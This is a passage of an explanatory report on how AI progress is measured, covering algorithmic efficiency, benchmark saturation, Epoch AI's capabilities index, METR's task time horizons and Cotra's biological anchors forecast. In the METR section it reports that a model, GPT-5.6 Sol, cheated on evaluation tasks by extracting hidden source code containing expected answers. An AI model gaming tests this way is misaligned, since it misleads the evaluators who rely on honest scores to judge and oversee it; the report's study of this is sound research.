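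Catch-up rates do not belong in this calculation. Multiplying 5x by MIRI's 60x would give 300x a year, but the 60x includes savings that followers make by copying more advanced models. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how long a dangerous capability will remain confined to the few companies that can afford to develop it. At 16x a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP two years later.

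Tadepalli shows how much can depend on the choice of estimate. He models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with no additional chips or people. One condition is that efficiency at least doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. He pools four estimates of yearly efficiency gains: 3.2x from the fall in running costs (given half the weight), 2.7x from language models, 2.5x from image recognition and 1.09x from the gains that don't depend on scale. The pooled rate is 2.5x a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4x a year. That gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, barely above the threshold of 1. The running-cost estimate alone would give 1.36, and the scale-independent one 0.1.

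In his simulations, progress keeps accelerating in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading that share as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Sustained acceleration occurs in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

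## Benchmark scores, the human range and combined indices

Every estimate of algorithmic progress holds a test score fixed, so it can be no more reliable than the test. Test scores are also the most direct evidence of what AI systems can do. One way to interpret them is to compare AI systems with people. AI Impacts has used such comparisons to work out how long AI takes to go from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best.

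### Crossing the human range

How long AI takes to go from beginner to champion affects how much warning people get. If it usually takes decades, a forecaster who sees beginner-level work today can expect a long period in which machines are useful but the best people are still better. If it usually takes three years, people need to start preparing quickly once AI reaches beginner level.

For each task, AI Impacts chose a measure of performance, looked for the scores of beginners and of the best people, and found the year a machine first reached each. The measure for chess is the Elo rating, which predicts how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800 and the human record at 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen. A program from 1957 played at about 800 and Rybka 1.2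 reached 2902 in 2006, so machines took 49 years to cross the human range. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show that it would have had the higher rating. The 1957 figure comes from a chart by Moravec that gives no source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1,000 around 1950, which would make the crossing longer.

AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Early Go programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings, but informed guesses place them above beginners by 1987. The end date is inferred from matches in 2017. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May, and in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, the October version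 should have beaten him in more than half.

In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Five people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median accuracy was 81%. AlexNet passed that in 2012 with 84.7%. For the top of the human range, AI Impacts used an expert who had studied many of the categories and got 5.1% of 1,500 pictures wrong. A network from 2015 had an error rate of 4.5%, so AI took three years to go from the median to the expert's level. With 1,500 pictures, the expert's error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the gap between the expert and the network.

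In the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts found that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level.

A spread of 3 to 49 years is too wide to give a rule for new tasks. The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI improves within it. Chess programs had to cover about 2,100 rating points. The range for ImageNet is probably much narrower, because people don't spend years learning to label photographs.

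The later crossings were faster, but this is weak evidence of a trend, because a list compiled in 2020 can include only crossings that had finished by then. If AI reached beginner level at a task in 2012, the list could include the crossing only if it took eight years or less.

The cases are also few and similar. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* adds English draughts and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, bringing the total to four games and two image tasks. None involves writing or conversation. Data on weak performers are hard to find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent attempt at the same question, changed direction partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

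### Why one benchmark makes a poor series

Chess ratings have no known upper limit, and the best program had reached 3558 by July 2020. Most benchmarks stop at 100%, which makes progress near the top hard to interpret. For example, the error rate of the best ImageNet systems fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Progress appears to slow after 2012 if measured by accuracy, which rose by about 6.5 percentage points a year before then and 3.6 after, but to speed up if measured by the error rate, which fell by 26% a year before then and 34% after.

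*Performance Trends in AI* (2017) originally claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing down. Its author withdrew the claim because, on a logarithmic scale of errors, progress was roughly linear from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

Taking a logarithm doesn't help when the best systems make almost no mistakes on a test. Test designers cannot easily avoid this saturation. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard distinguishes well only between models near that level. A test with questions of varied difficulty covers a wider range, but its results are noisier if it has few questions at each level.

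FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty problem hardly affects a weak model's score, because the model would probably have failed it anyway, but it limits how high a strong model can score. The corrections probably don't explain most of the rise, but they make its exact size uncertain.

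Faults in SWE-bench Verified became apparent as scores approached the top. The benchmark tests whether a model can write working fixes for 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after human reviewers had checked the problems, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

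OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined the 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026) reports that 35.5% required particular function names that the model had no way of knowing, and 18.8% checked for unrelated features. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, so a model that wrote only correct code could score no more than about 84% unless its code happened to pass the faulty tests.

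Some models may have solved problems from memory. The audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce exact fixes, which suggests that the fixes were in their training data. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked solutions raise it, so a score of 80% could be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Models that had scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, though this may be partly because Pro's problems are harder. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI significantly upgraded its software for running the test in February 2026, so its own older and newer scores are hard to compare.

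### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI gets around saturation by linking benchmarks that some of the same models have taken. Ho and colleagues describe the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. A benchmark with a steep slope soon saturates, so it can distinguish models over a narrower range of capability than one with a shallow slope.

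In an invented example, three benchmarks all have a slope of 1. An older model has taken the easy and medium benchmarks, and a newer model has taken the medium and hard ones. The medium benchmark is assigned a difficulty of 0. The older model scores 27% on it, which the formula gives when C − D is −1, so the older model's capability is −1. The newer model scores 73% on it, so the newer model's capability is 1. The older model also scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so the easy benchmark's difficulty is −2. The newer model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2.

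| | Easy (D = −2) | Medium (D = 0) | Hard (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (C = −1) | 73% | 27% | 5% (predicted) |
| Newer model (C = 1) | 95% (predicted) | 73% | 27% |

A third model that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50% has a capability of 2. It is three units ahead of the older model, although the two have no benchmark in common.

These distances all depend on the medium benchmark. If its slope were 2, the same two scores would put the first two models one unit apart instead of two. A nearly saturated benchmark would be a particularly poor link, because a few faulty questions could greatly change a model's position on the scale. With a slope of 1, scores of 50% and 52% are 0.08 units apart, but scores of 97% and 99% are 1.1 units apart.

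For the real index, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Software adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Because the curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, scores there have little influence on the estimates. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

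The formula depends only on differences, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy benchmark from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It refits the whole index when new results come in, which slightly changes older models' scores. OpenAI's o1, for example, went from 142.3 to 142.7 between two editions.

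### From 126 to 167 points

| Model | Release | ECI | Epoch AI's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

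The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The intervals are too wide for small leads to mean much. For example, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in any value with a published interval.

The top score has probably risen above 167 since then. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both on a test of business tasks. One reason to combine benchmarks into an index is that the ranking of models changes from one test to another.

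Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before and 15 after, though its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The faster pace has lasted, at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed, using data up to late 2025. They fitted a line with a single bend to the scores of the best models and estimated the date of the bend from the data. The best fit placed it in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The second slope was 1.95 times the first, just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

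A fitted trend line that is allowed to change slope will nearly always do so somewhere. To see how often their method gave false alarms, Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data in which the pace never changed. It found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They therefore recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study. When they added the sparse data from before 2023 to the real data, the estimated acceleration shrank to 1.7 times.

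Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a more demanding test. It fits several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to part of the data and compares how well each predicts the rest. An extra bend that only follows noise should make these predictions worse. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines predicted these three best. This is much better evidence than the single bend, although the three measures cover many of the same models.

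The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. That release came five months after the estimated break, but an estimate from so few frontier models could easily be off by that much. Slow progress in the year after GPT-4 may also have exaggerated the contrast. Ho and colleagues estimate that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was only 0.07 units above GPT-4.

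### Objections and replies

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI's unit has no meaning outside the index. It compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

Epoch AI agrees that a single index value means nothing by itself, but says that differences between values are meaningful, because the scale is linear and a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It also publishes curves that convert an index value into expected scores on particular benchmarks. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

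The conversions make the index more useful, but the linearity comes from the assumed formula. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve. Stretching or squeezing the upper part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but change the size of the speed-up, so "nearly doubled" is true only on Epoch AI's scale. On that scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that the GPT-3 estimate is poor.

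The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. They refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, which shows that no single benchmark drives the trend. This test can't detect a bias in the whole collection, because every random subset shares that bias.

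A single number also leaves out differences between models. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models do better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

Comparing AI with people is harder still. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to the data and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. A claim such as "AI passed the average person at 140 points" would make little sense on a single scale, but an index with several scores might eventually measure the human range across many tasks at once.

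AI companies also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks and choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI accepts that this can inflate some values, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. To limit the effect of selective reporting, it runs some benchmarks itself and takes results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

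Ho and colleagues tried to measure the inflation by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which a leading company had published a score with ten on which no leading company had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which equals about two months of progress at the recent pace. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

That is mildly reassuring, but the test is weak. With 19 benchmarks, it could easily miss a moderate effect, and a company can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it. Training on one set of programming problems may also raise scores on similar unpublished ones. Google DeepMind, one of the companies the test examines, funded the study and employs two of its five authors, although the code is public.

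The *y-axis* post extends this objection to the speed-up itself. Models and benchmarks shape each other, so the 2024 accelerations in the ECI and METR's time horizon may reflect a shared measurement flaw rather than confirm each other. For example, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning at about that time, which works best on problems with answers that a computer can check. Most benchmarks consist of such problems, so scores could speed up even if progress on other work did not. The test on held-back data can't rule this out, because the same bias would affect those scores too.

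## The length of tasks AI can complete

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon expresses capability in a unit everyone understands, the working time of a skilled person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. The chart of these horizons has become famous well beyond AI research. Wall Street investors study it, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

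### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software and research. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 30 seconds at most, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. They include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast (eight hours). The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

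METR measured how long the tasks take people by timing paid professionals with about five years' experience, who earned bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff timed the very short tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had completed under these conditions.

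METR then gives each AI model tools for running commands and editing files, lets it try each task about eight times, and counts every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other adjustable number, β, sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The graph of P against the logarithm of t is an S-shaped curve.

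A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

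### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

and the two reported figures imply a β of about 0.585. With so small a β, success falls very gradually. The curve gives 72% at one hour and 43% at eight hours, so a model has to be given tasks about a tenth as long to raise its success rate from 50% to 80%. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

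Failures on easy tasks are one reason that the curves are so flat. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine. It fell because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit the easy failures. A top model's 50% horizon therefore depends partly on how often it fails easy tasks.

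The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues that a measure requiring only 50% success gives no information about reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that models had plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if the required success rate was 80% or 95%. METR answers that the trend is much the same at 50% and 80%. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. This similarity is weaker support than it looks because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, and Thomas Kwa, in a 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations, says they are not fully independent.

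Kwa also accepts that some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Taken literally, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but METR doesn't have the data to check that part of the curve.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The table uses the suite's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

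| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
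| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR's result: May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, each model's confidence interval overlaps with the next one's. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. But a task suite that happens to contain hard tasks lowers the estimate for every model, so METR is more confident about the slope of the trend than about any single model's horizon.

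### How the starting date changes the trend

The 2025 paper reports that the best models' horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, based on a line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. METR's January 2026 update gives three different doubling times, depending on the start date of the fitted line.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on 1.1 |
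|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time. It leaves out the slower early years, but it also leaves very few points, because the new suite has only 11 record-setting models, all from 2023 or later. (The 196-day figure for that suite borrows the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

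The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The new suite shortened it by a fifth for models since 2023, mainly because it lowered the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The March 2026 correction had a smaller effect on the trend. METR's software had penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow and moved the 50% point of strong models towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at one doubling every 89 days. A trend with that doubling time has 6.7 doublings in 600 days. If the final value falls by 20% and the first is unchanged, there are 6.4 doublings, and the doubling time rises to about 93 days.

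Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months but wrongly attributes the figure to the original plot, which showed seven. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every four and a half months.

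Some of the apparent speed-up may come from measuring task difficulty by the time humans take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models' horizons passed through most of that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in December 2024. Lee puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes. This would steepen a trend that starts in 2023 or 2024. But horizons kept growing quickly afterwards, from one hour to 12 in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every 100 days.

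Fithian's result also bears on an older objection from Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they say that measuring a problem's difficulty by how long it takes people is a flawed premise. Human time is clearly a rough guide, but in the 2025 paper its logarithm explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

### Running out of long tasks

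To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions. By February, METR (2026) described the new suite as "nearly saturated".

METR had few tasks long enough to measure Claude Opus 4.6 well. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers the model's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of research problems on which the model succeeded far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any public tasks from the suite, and METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the result was.

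The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. In noisy data, the largest values tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks may be shorter than METR thinks. A rough correction would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. But Kwa and colleagues expected METR to underestimate the length of long tasks, because it counts only successful attempts, and people who failed might have needed much more time to finish. It is unclear which error is larger.

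Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

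| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. All three rules for scoring cheating attempts have problems. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes credits the model for the wrong skill. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not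 change its conclusions.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. They involve no colleagues or competitors, and a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers the tasks so contrived that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

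Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest problems. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so they cover only a small part of the range of messiness found in ordinary work.

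A smaller experiment used real repairs to METR's own software. Its maintainers were five to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' success rates fitted METR's curves only if task length was based on the contractors' time. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a new hire's work, which someone who knows the software might do in seven to 24 minutes.

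Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly.

Data from inside AI companies now offer a more direct check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolates from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap between contractors and maintainers could explain much of this difference, but not all of it.

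His finding about the trend is more damaging to METR's case. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted, which suggests that AI performance on messy work may not improve at the same rate. But this covers only a few months, and researchers choose which tasks to give the models. If they choose harder problems as the models improve, the success rate at a given length will rise more slowly than ability does.

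### The people behind the timings

Witkin also calls METR's sample of human workers exceedingly small and biased. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where most of the progress in frontier models' horizons took place in 2025. Good tasks and human timings are expensive, and an author of the 2025 paper wrote in reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*: "We basically made the fewest tasks we could to get acceptable error bars."

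Kwa argues that random errors in the timings hardly affect the doubling time, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. This argument holds for the long-run trend but is weaker for the recent acceleration, because most of the long tasks have no human timings and their lengths are estimated. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured change of pace in 2025.

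By METR's method, the human workers had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early, and some lacked the right expertise.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with people by estimating the task length at which a model's success rate drops to the human rate. Using METR's timings, Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with people. If better-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, it would match them only on tasks of up to about 36 minutes. But this would move the projected date of parity only from early to late 2026, because this task length is growing fast enough to soon make up for even a large error in its current estimate.

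### What METR has tried since

In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, while METR estimates that people spend around $2,500 on each 1%. The measure doesn't need a pass mark, but METR based its estimate of what people spend largely on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates.

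On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

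## How the measurements enter forecasts of transformative AI

To get a date for transformative AI from the data series described so far, a forecaster picks a quantity that is growing, decides how far it has to grow, and assumes a rate. Forecasters have done this with training compute, with the length of tasks AI can complete, and lately with a mixture of task lengths, company revenue and the speed at which programmers work. The growth rates come from data, but the threshold is always a judgement that nobody can check until AI reaches it.

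### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), asked when a developer would first be able to afford the training run for a transformative model. Her model compares the training compute such a run would need, counted at the efficiency of 2020's algorithms, with the effective compute a developer can buy in a given year:

affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

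The probability of transformative AI by 2040, for example, is the probability that the training run needs no more compute than a developer can afford in 2040.

Estimates of the brain's computing power affect only the requirement. Nobody knew how much compute the run would need, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The most extreme is the total computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The central ones imagine a network that does about as much computing per second as a human brain, and estimate how much training it would need:

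training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is how long the network must run on each data point before it gets feedback on its performance. For a hypothetical network that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns from 10^12 data points, training takes 10^27 FLOP if each data point lasts a second and about 3 × 10^34 FLOP if each lasts a year. Cotra's versions of this term ranged from seconds to years.

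Cotra then took a weighted average of the anchors. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, she gave them 90% of the weight in total and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The median was around 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s.

### Which inputs the date depends on

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data. Cotra's model implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6x a year. It grew 10.7x a year from 2020 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, so he is not a neutral judge of forecasts with longer timelines.

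The distance to cover was roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which makes the effect of the growth rate easy to work out.

| Growth of effective compute per year | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | Years added if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 10.7x | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 15x (compute at 5x, algorithms at 3x) | 10.2 | 0.9 |

Counting from 2020, these rates give dates of about 2042, 2032 and 2030. Cotra's median was later than 2042. Constant growth is a simplification, since budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. Any model in which spending levels off gives later dates.

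Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. She left out the trend towards longer training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year instead of 200%. That underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6x and 10.7x on a logarithmic scale.

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found a gain of 1.7x a year. She assumed slower progress than that because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other main inputs. Around 30% of the error in this input came from her adjustment, and the rest came from the evidence she started with. The corrected figure of 3x a year is also uncertain, as the range of 1x to 50x in the Rosetta Stone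 analysis shows.

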